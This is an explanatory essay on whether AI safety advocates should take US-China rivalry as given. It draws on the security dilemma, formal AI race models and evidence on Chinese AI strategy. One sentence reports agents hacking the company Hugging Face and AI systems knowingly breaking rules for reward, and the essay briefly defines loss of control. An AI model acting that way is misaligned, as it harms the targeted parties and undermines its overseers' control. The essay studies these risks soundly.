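# Should AI safety advocates take great-power competition as given?

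## What it means to take rivalry between great powers as given

AI safety advocates are researchers, organisations and campaigners who try to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Most of the companies that build the most capable systems are American or Chinese, and the two governments are rivals. For safety advocates, taking this rivalry as given means accepting it as a fixed condition and looking for proposals that each government would adopt for its own reasons. The alternative is to try to reduce the rivalry.

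Much of AI safety advocates' work so far has tried to influence the two great powers from outside. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht reviews what advocates have tried in middle powers, which are influential states without a frontier AI industry comparable to that of the United States or China. Advocates have pushed for safety regulation in the European Union and Britain, lobbied governments to press Washington and Beijing, called for "red lines" at the United Nations and sought signatories for a treaty. Leicht thinks this approach is failing because the United States will not let other countries dictate its AI policy. He wants advocates to argue from each country's national interest instead.

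Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Paul Triolo observed in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that American and Chinese companies are far ahead of everyone else in developing it. This is largely because training a frontier system takes huge numbers of advanced chips, data centres to hold them, electricity to run them and investors to pay for it all. The law professors Arbel and Tokson, in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), attribute much of the American lead before late 2024 to chips, data and capital. They expect the limits in future to be hardware, industrial capacity and electric power, where China may have the advantage.

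Loss of control is the catastrophe that matters most in this debate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control impossible or extremely costly. It requires systems that are capable of undermining human control, have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also counts cases in which people passively cede control and no system resists them. The *International AI Safety Report* found that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but showed early signs of them, and that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control is. Later evidence is more worrying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung,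 2026) cites the investigations into the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. A state may be overtaken, the race may start a war, or people may lose control of the AI. Loss of control would hurt the winner as badly as the loser, so even hostile governments have at least one interest in common.

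### Rivalry, race and arms race

Rivalry is lasting competition between states for relative power. A race is a narrower kind of competition, in which each side hurries because it believes finishing first matters. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon, and after the race ended in 1969 they stayed rivals for two more decades. Similarly, the American and Chinese governments would still quarrel over Taiwan if language models did not exist.

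People disagree about whether the United States and China are racing over AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Arbel and Tokson reply that a race has a finish line and that competition in AI has none, because knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson allow that an AI system good enough to improve itself might be an exception, compounding its advantage until nobody could catch up, but they doubt it because returns to research usually diminish. Rendall and colleagues give the possibility more weight, and think that AI coding agents, which now do much of the engineering behind new AI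 systems, arguably show its early stages.

However, a race requires only that governments believe there is a finish line, whether or not one exists, and one government can believe this without the other. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the two states are rivals, but only one is racing, largely against what it expects the other to do.

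"Arms race" has a stricter meaning. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which military spending in two or more countries must grow abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing with each other, not because of domestic politics. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent and sometimes by as much as 25. AI did not meet that test in 2021, and Scharre later told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the label for AI competition as a whole for this reason, but accept that the competition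 could include an arms race in military uses of AI.

A treaty that ended a race would not end the rivalry, so much of the danger of war would remain. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that arms races do not reliably cause wars, and that the connection depends on factors such as rivalry and the balance between attack and defence. Advocates who cannot affect the rivalry might still slow a race.

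### The security dilemma

Two states can be rivals even if neither wants to attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives the standard explanation, starting from Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who suspects that a companion will leave has good reason to leave first, and voicing the suspicion makes the problem worse. States are in a similar position because no authority above them can enforce their promises.

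International politics adds a further difficulty called the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer often make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its sea lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended. Scharre, following the political scientist Charles Glaser, notes that making the other side less secure is not always bad, because it may deter aggression. It does harm when the other side responds and both end up poorer or in more danger than before.

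Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he divides into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack, and the answer largely determines whether an arms race starts. The second is whether the side that strikes first has an advantage, given the forces both sides already have, and this determines how dangerous a crisis is. The other variable is whether defensive weapons and policies look different from offensive ones. Where they do, a state can protect itself without alarming others, and a state that buys offensive weapons reveals its aggressive intentions. Jervis combines the two variables into four "worlds".

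| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even states content with what they have behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 comes closest. | The dilemma persists, but states can often find compatible policies. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. An aggressor's weapons give warning. | Doubly stable. |

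Europe's place in the table depended on its leaders' mistaken belief in 1914 that whoever attacked first would win quickly. In the war that followed, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if governments had understood the technology they had, Europe would have been in the doubly stable world all along. There would have been no world government in either case, so the difference came from what leaders believed about their weapons.

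AI belongs in the upper row. A system that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or exploit a rival's, and Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. It is less clear which column AI belongs in. Some analysts fear that it will favour the attacker, for instance by helping to develop biological weapons or find a rival's nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat even superintelligent attempts to disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues observe that groundless fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. So the danger can rise or fall with technology and belief, even while the rivalry continues.

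### Three readings of "given"

"We should take great-power competition as given" can mean at least three things. It can be a forecast that the rivalry between the United States and China will last. It can be a planning assumption that nothing we do will change the level of rivalry, so we should plan as though it were fixed. Or it can be an endorsement, a value judgement that our side should win. A person can hold any of these without the other two.

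Someone who accepts the forecast of decades of rivalry may still reject the planning assumption, because they think advocates can make the rivalry milder. A small charity may accept the planning assumption without the forecast if it believes that a change of leaders could end the rivalry next year, but that nothing the charity does will bring that about. Leicht's argument is similar, since it rests on what advocates in middle powers can achieve and does not depend on which great power ought to prevail. A person may also hold the endorsement without the other two views, wanting the United States to win a contest that he expects to be short and thinks advocates could cool.

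Of the three, only the planning assumption bears directly on strategy, and whether it is true depends on who makes it. A president may be well able to change the level of rivalry even if a campaign group cannot. The assumption also does not follow from the forecast, because rivalry could continue whether or not a given effort would reduce it.

### The argument and its premises

The case for taking rivalry as given, in the sense of the planning assumption, has five premises:

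1. Rivalry will last through the decisive years, when AI could first shift the balance of power sharply or escape human control.
2. Safety advocates cannot much reduce it.
3. Governments reject or reverse proposals that seem to cost them relative power.
4. Enough useful safety measures serve states' own interests.
5. Working with competition does not make it much worse.

If all five hold, advocates should put most of their effort into incentive-compatible proposals, which a government would carry out for its own reasons and without trusting its rival.

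The first premise's forecast that rivalry will continue is more likely to hold if the decisive years come soon. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most competent people at most cognitive work, within a decade. The rivalry is fairly likely to last another five years, but over twenty years leaders change and relations between states can too.

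On the second premise, realists in international relations would say that hardly anyone can reduce rivalry, let alone a campaign group, because the lack of a world government drives states to compete. Jervis's variables leave more room for influence. Safety researchers can help to produce evidence about whether AI favours attack or defence, which could change what governments fear.

The third premise is about domestic politics, where China constantly comes up as a reason not to regulate. Vice President Vance has warned that if America paused for safety it might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar arguments in use in China. The fourth premise depends on the word "enough". Some safety measures clearly suit governments, but those measures might not prevent loss of control, and a list of popular but minor reforms would not be enough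 to support the argument.

Critics press the fifth premise hardest. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can produce one, because each country's extra investment looks like hostile intent to the other, which then invests more. The same worry arises within the safety community, where the forum post *Careless talk on US-China AI competition* criticised a 2023 newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, for coverage that the post's author thought encouraged a mindset of conflict. Campaigners could inflame a rivalry even if they are too weak to calm it, because officials and companies who already want money and freedom from regulation will readily repeat an argument that helps them, but have no such motive to repeat a call for restraint.

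Proposals differ greatly in how easily they can be reconciled with great-power rivalry. A unilateral American pause in frontier development is especially hard to reconcile with it. In Jervis's terms, the United States would cooperate while China remained free not to, and he regards the harm from being exploited in that position as the strongest force behind the security dilemma. The pause makes sense only if that harm is tolerable, for example because China is not racing or because losing control of AI is a greater danger than falling behind.

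A verified mutual pause requires less, because the two states could go on distrusting each other. Each would have to prefer a joint pause to a joint race and be able to detect cheating before it became decisive. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* proposes progressively stronger milestones for cooperation, on a path verifiable enough that no rational government would want to pursue secret unilateral development.

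Protecting AI models from theft doesn't require rivalry to ease, and the more a government fears its rival, the more it will want to protect them. Arbel and Tokson report that the American company Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in which Chinese developers extracted its models' outputs to train their own. Better security seems close to Jervis's bars on the windows, a defence that threatens nobody. But if a rival relies on espionage to keep up, stronger protection widens the gap, and the rival may see it as part of a bid for dominance.

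### Caution and competition

Safety advocates have disagreed along similar lines for years. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described two frames. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing powerful AI too fast or too recklessly, so the priorities are to build trust between the major powers and reduce the pressure to hurry. In the "competition" frame, the most important factor is which governments and companies develop it first. Each side often regards the actions the other favours as harmful.

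Karnofsky gave weight to both frames but feared that people would overrate competition by default, because they warm more easily to helping the good side win than to avoiding a disaster that hurts everyone, they are overconfident about which side is good, and speeding up a favoured country or company is exciting and pays well. He traced much of the disagreement to the technical question of how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to build AI systems that do not develop aims at odds with human ones. If alignment is easy, the first developer to build powerful AI will probably control it, so it matters a great deal who that is, but if alignment is very hard, coming first may be worthless. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the risk from alignment failures below 5 percent and others put it above 95 percent.

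Karnofsky's frames concern which outcomes matter most, whereas the planning assumption that rivalry is given concerns what advocates can change. He noted that either frame can lead to actions usually associated with the other. For example, someone who holds the caution frame, and so fears recklessness most, may take the rivalry as given and want one country to hurry now so that it gains a lead long enough to take its time later.

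## How competition lowers safety in a simple model

Competition could make AI less safe by rewarding developers who skimp on precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a small mathematical model, and many later models of AI races build on it. The model is useful here because it represents the intensity of the rivalry as a single number.

Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

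Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

### Why the leader cuts corners

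Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. If the follower holds back, the leader wins. Holding back is therefore worth s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value the follower puts on that outcome. The follower holds back if

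s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e. The follower sets its own safety at s − Δ. It loses, but it would win if the leader took any more precautions. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

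With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses s = 0.25. The follower would then get 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 from overtaking and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 from holding back. The table shows what happens when the lead or the enmity changes.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
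| 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 | 78% |

Doubling the lead improves safety as much as halving the enmity. The last row describes advocates who win support for American AI by presenting China as a mortal threat. This lengthens the lead by a tenth but raises enmity from 0.8 to 1, which leaves the leader less safe. To offset the added enmity, the lead would have to grow by a quarter, to 0.25. Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, so the figures only illustrate the trade-off.

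Taking rivalry as given amounts to holding enmity, e, fixed. This does no harm if an advocate's actions don't affect e, but if they raise it, the assumption hides the resulting loss of safety. The effect also depends on whose enmity they raise. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, but in the derivation above the follower decides whether to gamble. If the United States leads, hostile talk in Washington reduces safety mainly by making the Chinese government more afraid of an American victory.

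Armstrong and colleagues called enmity "something that we can work on", for instance by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They offered no evidence that such efforts succeed, so their paper does not settle whether safety advocates can reduce rivalry.

Enmity in this sense is also broader than dislike. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that it can be high because two states are already rivals or because the technology would make losing dangerous. The American government would presumably have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter rivals are unlikely to accept much extra risk for a slightly better fighter jet. Someone who cannot improve relations between two governments may still be able to correct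 an exaggerated belief about what the winner would gain.

### More teams and more information

Extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink the leader's lead, and a leader with a smaller lead takes more risks. Armstrong and colleagues assume that capabilities vary evenly between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is µ/(n + 1). If µ and e are both 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, the probability of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour encouraging teams to merge. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

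Their result on information is less intuitive. For two teams, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| What teams know | High enmity, skill matters a lot (e = 1, µ = 2) | Lower enmity, skill matters little (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, safety is highest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because they can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would be worth the risk. When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When everyone's capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind. Which of these last two situations is less safe depends on enmity and µ.

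In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and call a race "decisive" if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. The original model is the extreme case, in which any advantage guarantees victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to help a team win. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and the project became faster and more secretive.

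Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When states know each other's capabilities, one that is far behind may give up, but two that are close may both hurry. Armstrong and colleagues found that the incentive to hurry is the stronger effect in a highly decisive race between bitter rivals. When luck matters more, the tendency to give up is stronger, and openness is safer than secrecy.

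Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s as an example of the harm that secrecy can do. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that honest disclosure might have prevented the race. However, the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965 and added most of them after learning it was ahead, so ignorance cannot explain the whole buildup. Openness can also speed up a race, as it did in 1957 when the launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that the space race was close.

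The outcome also depends on whether teams can react to each other over time. As *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out, teams in the original model cannot, because they choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. If capabilities run ahead of safety, both companies face a risk of disaster. They race when this risk is low, but when it is high enough, a mutual slowdown can last and unrestrained racing cannot. At levels of risk in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

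Openness helps in this setting because a company that sees its rival speed up can respond by racing, and that threat deters the rival. The longer a company can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before anyone reacts, and the harder a slowdown is to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, revealing just once that the race is close could be dangerous, but continuous monitoring could make restraint possible between states that do not trust each other.

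### When safer technology raises the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, describes conditions under which safety research backfires, although many safety advocates would regard such research as the one activity that helps whatever the state of the rivalry. In the paper's model, two states learn about a technology over time, passing through three levels of knowledge. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can deploy without risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

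In one example, one state is ahead and each thinks losing would be 30 percent as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful version of the AI available carries a risk of disaster below about 17 percent, both states always deploy it. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind may wait. Above about 20 percent, the leader may wait too, and if its rival catches up, both use the weaker and safer version.

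Suppose safety researchers reduce the risk of each full deployment from 21 percent to 16 percent. Two states that could have held off at the higher risk now both deploy. With Stafford and colleagues' values for the other quantities, the overall probability of disaster rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. Further research would lower it again, but even at 5 percent per deployment, the lowest risk the example allows, disaster would be slightly more likely than when the states held off. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes.

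The effect depends on states being cautious at first. When enmity is high, they are already willing to deploy dangerous technology, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the total risk. An advocate who believes the rivalry between the United States and China is intense therefore has less reason to worry that safety research will backfire. In other cases, Stafford and colleagues suggest, researchers might delay sharing small improvements until they add up to a large one, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

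Stafford and colleagues model a different kind of safety improvement from Fudenberg and Koh, which explains why their results seem to conflict. In Stafford and colleagues' model, deploying now becomes less dangerous, which makes waiting less attractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's, safety catches up faster, so less is lost by waiting and a slowdown is easier to sustain. Both papers imply that states or companies are more willing to race when they think the danger is low.

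Stafford and colleagues also find that a longer lead doesn't always make a race safer. In the formula s = Δ/e, a longer lead always helps because a follower who cannot overtake the leader gains nothing by being reckless. In their model, a follower can still win by luck. If it badly wants to avoid losing and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of working, it deploys before it understands the risks, and the race can be more dangerous than if the two were level. The follower gives up only if it is so far behind that it has little chance of winning.

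*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural evidence for this. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to whether their opponent had played safe. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, which have advisers and much more to lose. But it suggests that laggards can be reckless without the perfect calculation that the models assume.

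Most changes in Stafford and colleagues' model can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the circumstances, but more enmity either raises it or has no effect. Stafford and colleagues therefore warn outsiders against trying to manage the gap between two great powers, and think that reducing enmity may work better.

### Changing the assumptions

The formula s = Δ/e rests on several assumptions that are doubtful for the United States and China. One is that the race has a single winner and that only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that the loser can cause disasters too, since a state that is behind may run dangerous tests. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. But if Arbel and Tokson are right that no lead in AI lasts, a state loses little by coming second, so e is small and states have less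 reason to skip precautions.

Another assumption is that safety always slows a team down. Rendall and colleagues agree that developing artificial general intelligence is faster and easier without regard for safety. But some precautions also make a product work better, and a company would take those anyway. Suppose that safety up to 0.5 costs no speed and only further precautions do. The follower cannot go faster by dropping below 0.5, so a leader who is 0.2 ahead can choose s = 0.7 without falling behind, even at maximum enmity. If all safety improved performance, every team would choose complete safety regardless of the rivalry. Competition therefore mainly reduces precautions that bring no commercial or military benefit, such as delaying a deployment for months of testing.

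States are also not single actors. Armstrong and colleagues wrote about development teams, so applying their model to governments requires a further assumption. If the two most capable developers are both American companies, the gap that limits the leader's safety is the one between them. Better relations with China would then do less good than the formula suggests, and coordination among American companies would do more. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add that governing parties compete to stay in power, which can lead them to favour short-term policies over the long-term national interest.

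The model also assumes that everyone agrees about the danger. A follower that thinks AI is safe even without precautions will overtake whenever it can, so the leader must stay fast enough that the follower cannot win even by taking none. With a lead of 0.2, this means s = 0.2, the same as if the follower had the maximum enmity of 1. An advocate who convinces the follower's government that the danger is real can therefore do as much good as one who reduces its hostility.

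### If losing control is worse than losing the race

The case for taking rivalry as given depends most on how governments compare losing control with losing the race. Only relative values count in the model, so e is the ratio of what a state loses if its rival wins safely to what it loses if there is a disaster, with both losses measured from its own safe victory. A government that values victory at 1 and both defeat and disaster at 0 has e = 1. If it comes to value disaster at −4 but still values defeat at 0, its e falls to 1/5, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety.

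Roussel and colleagues say that their model differs from Armstrong and colleagues' by letting the harm from losing control exceed the value of winning, but rescaling the older model has the same effect. Their more important change is to give each state only two options, racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe or pausing, which they treat as perfectly safe. Two states that fear catastrophe enough may then face what Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), call a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as Rousseau's stag hunt.

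Roussel and colleagues' formulas show how much states must fear losing control before they will pause. Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything and luck plays little part. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race. Above that ratio, a joint pause is stable if each state expects the other to keep it. A state pauses while its rival is racing only if the ratio is above about 8.9. When luck plays a larger part, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

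These figures depend on a generous assumption about pausing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states that both pause still each have an even chance of being first to a safe superintelligence. If a joint pause meant that neither got it, the 1.6 would rise to about 5.7. If pausing alone meant giving up all chance of winning, a state would never pause alone, because its rival's project would carry the same 15 percent risk either way.

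## Whether the rivalry over AI is fixed

The case for taking rivalry as given first assumes that the rivalry will last through the decisive years for AI. Scholars of international relations disagree about what makes states rivals, and so about how quickly rivalries can change.

### Why states become rivals

Kenneth Waltz set out structural realism in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He ignores leaders, ideologies and forms of government, and explains how states behave by the lack of any authority above them and by how power is distributed among them. A state that neglects its own defence may not survive, so even one that wants only to be left alone has to watch how strong the others are. It may also refuse a deal that benefits both sides, because the other side might gain more and use the difference against it. When two states are much stronger than the rest, each is the main danger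 to the other.

John Mearsheimer's version, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), is bleaker. Waltz thinks states mostly want enough power to be safe, and that those that seek more provoke others into resisting them. Mearsheimer replies that no state can know how much power is enough, or what its rivals will want in ten years, so great powers take whatever advantage they can get without unacceptable losses. He has long predicted that China's growth would bring it into conflict with the United States, whoever governed the two countries.

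Alexander Wendt answered Waltz in "Anarchy Is What States Make of It" (1992). He argued that a state can't tell whom to fear just from the lack of a world government. As he later put it, Americans worry more about five North Korean nuclear weapons than about five hundred British ones. In Wendt's account, states learn to be enemies. One makes a move, the other guesses what it means and responds, and after enough rounds each has good evidence that the other is hostile. They can also unlearn this. Wendt's example was Mikhail Gorbachev, who stopped treating the West as an enemy and made it hard for the West to go on treating the Soviet Union as one. Wendt did not think this was easy, because each side's expectations confirm the other's and governments have made commitments at home that are hard to break.

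### Three years and ten years

American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and the two governments then worked together against the Soviet Union. By the late 2010s they were rivals again. There was no world government at any point, so its absence cannot explain these changes. Waltz's other feature, the distribution of power, explains them better, since a common fear of the Soviet Union brought the two states together and China's growth drove them apart. By this logic, the rivalry would ease if a common enemy appeared or if one of the two fell far behind. Neither looks likely within three years. Over ten years, AI could bring about either, although a dangerous AI system would unite the two governments only if they feared it more than they feared each other.

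Relations between the United States and China have changed character twice in the 77 years since the Chinese Communists took power. If such changes came at random at that rate, the chance of another would be 7 or 8 percent within three years and about 23 percent within ten. These estimates are very rough, because two events are far too few for a proper forecast, and the more recent one made relations worse.

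Gorbachev is the best evidence that rivalry can end quickly. He became Soviet leader in 1985, and the Cold War was over within six years. Realists reply that he was making the best of a decline, since the Soviet economy could no longer support the competition. China is not in that position. Either way, the change also needed a leader who wanted it, and there are few chances to get one. The United States will hold one presidential election in the next three years and three in the next ten. Xi Jinping is 73 and has no term limit.

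So both theories support the forecast over three years, and Wendt's allows for more change over ten. Neither implies that rivals must race for superintelligence. Mearsheimer argues that great powers put survival first, so a government that expected such a race to end in loss of control would have a realist reason to stay out of it. But Waltz expects states to copy whatever military methods work for their rivals. If AI gave the United States a visible military advantage, he would expect China to follow, whatever its current plans.

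### Whether both sides want the same prize

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies the risks of frontier AI, argues that China is not in the race that Americans describe. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2026 book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls this fiction dangerous partly because it could become self-fulfilling. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he writes that China's strategy prioritizes long-term development.

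Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* examines the evidence. Its author co-wrote a related paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article is not an independent check on his claims, but it cites Chinese plans and quotes several specialists on China. The table below shows what each party seems to want. The row on American companies comes from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), and the other rows come from the Transformer article.

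| Who | What winning would mean | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American AI companies | Building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before authoritarian states do | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on it |
| Biden administration | Reaching AGI first, for fear that the winner's advantage would be permanent | Officials said in private that every move was calculated to keep China from getting there first |
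| Trump administration | Having the world run on American chips, software and standards | A White House adviser called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction" |
| Chinese government | Economic growth and relief from demographic problems | Its broadest AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence |
| Several Chinese AI companies | AGI, on a much smaller budget | The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said so |

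China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through economies over decades and gave no country a sudden victory. A Politburo study session that Xi led in April 2025 called for AI "strongly oriented toward applications". The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than a threshold to cross. Some of China's most eminent computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think it will require a body that can act in the physical world.

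The Chinese government's actions are consistent with this view. To build AGI by the methods American companies use, a state programme would have to pool China's scarce computing power, and Transformer reports no concerted attempt to do that. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review that the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian, had few or no military links and were working on civilian uses.

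All this evidence is indirect. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes, policy debates in Beijing happen in private, so outsiders have to infer the government's intentions from public statements and successive drafts of rules. A government that had decided to race might well not announce it.

Other evidence, however, suggests that China is competing to lead in AI. In 2017 the Chinese government announced a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of a race date from that plan. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths" for general AI, which is cautious wording but goes further than the AI+ Initiative. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the eventual goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that a race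 needs at least two competitors trying to win. It also cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan of investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

Chinese companies have also kept up well with American ones, which casts doubt on the claim that they are running a different race. An analysis from the Lowy Institute describes them as "doggedly in pursuit", sometimes closer to the American models and sometimes further behind. It predicts that if an American company reaches superintelligence, they will follow soon after, much as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, assumes the contest between the superpowers is a race. He sees two races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two states,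 both limited only by money and physical constraints.

These facts are compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's main claim, because a state can follow closely without trying to come first. Following is cheaper, since the leader pays for the failed experiments. It could also be safer, because a follower content to have the same technology a few months later has no reason to take risks to overtake the leader, and a leader that knew this could be more careful.

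### Why China might be holding back

Americans who favor racing commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did, so American restraint would gain nothing. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that people usually don't examine the assumptions behind a race. Whether this assumption about China is right depends on why China is not visibly racing now, and there are at least three possible reasons.

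One explanation for China's restraint is that it lacks the money and chips to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to commit everything to scale. Zhipu, one of those laboratories, had raised about $2 billion from investors, including through its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. If money and chips are the only obstacle, China's restraint will last until it has more of them, and the advocates of racing are largely right.

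Another possibility is that Chinese leaders do not believe in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers in general to dismiss it as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence. Restraint based on disbelief could end suddenly, after an impressive American result or a speech that persuades the Politburo.

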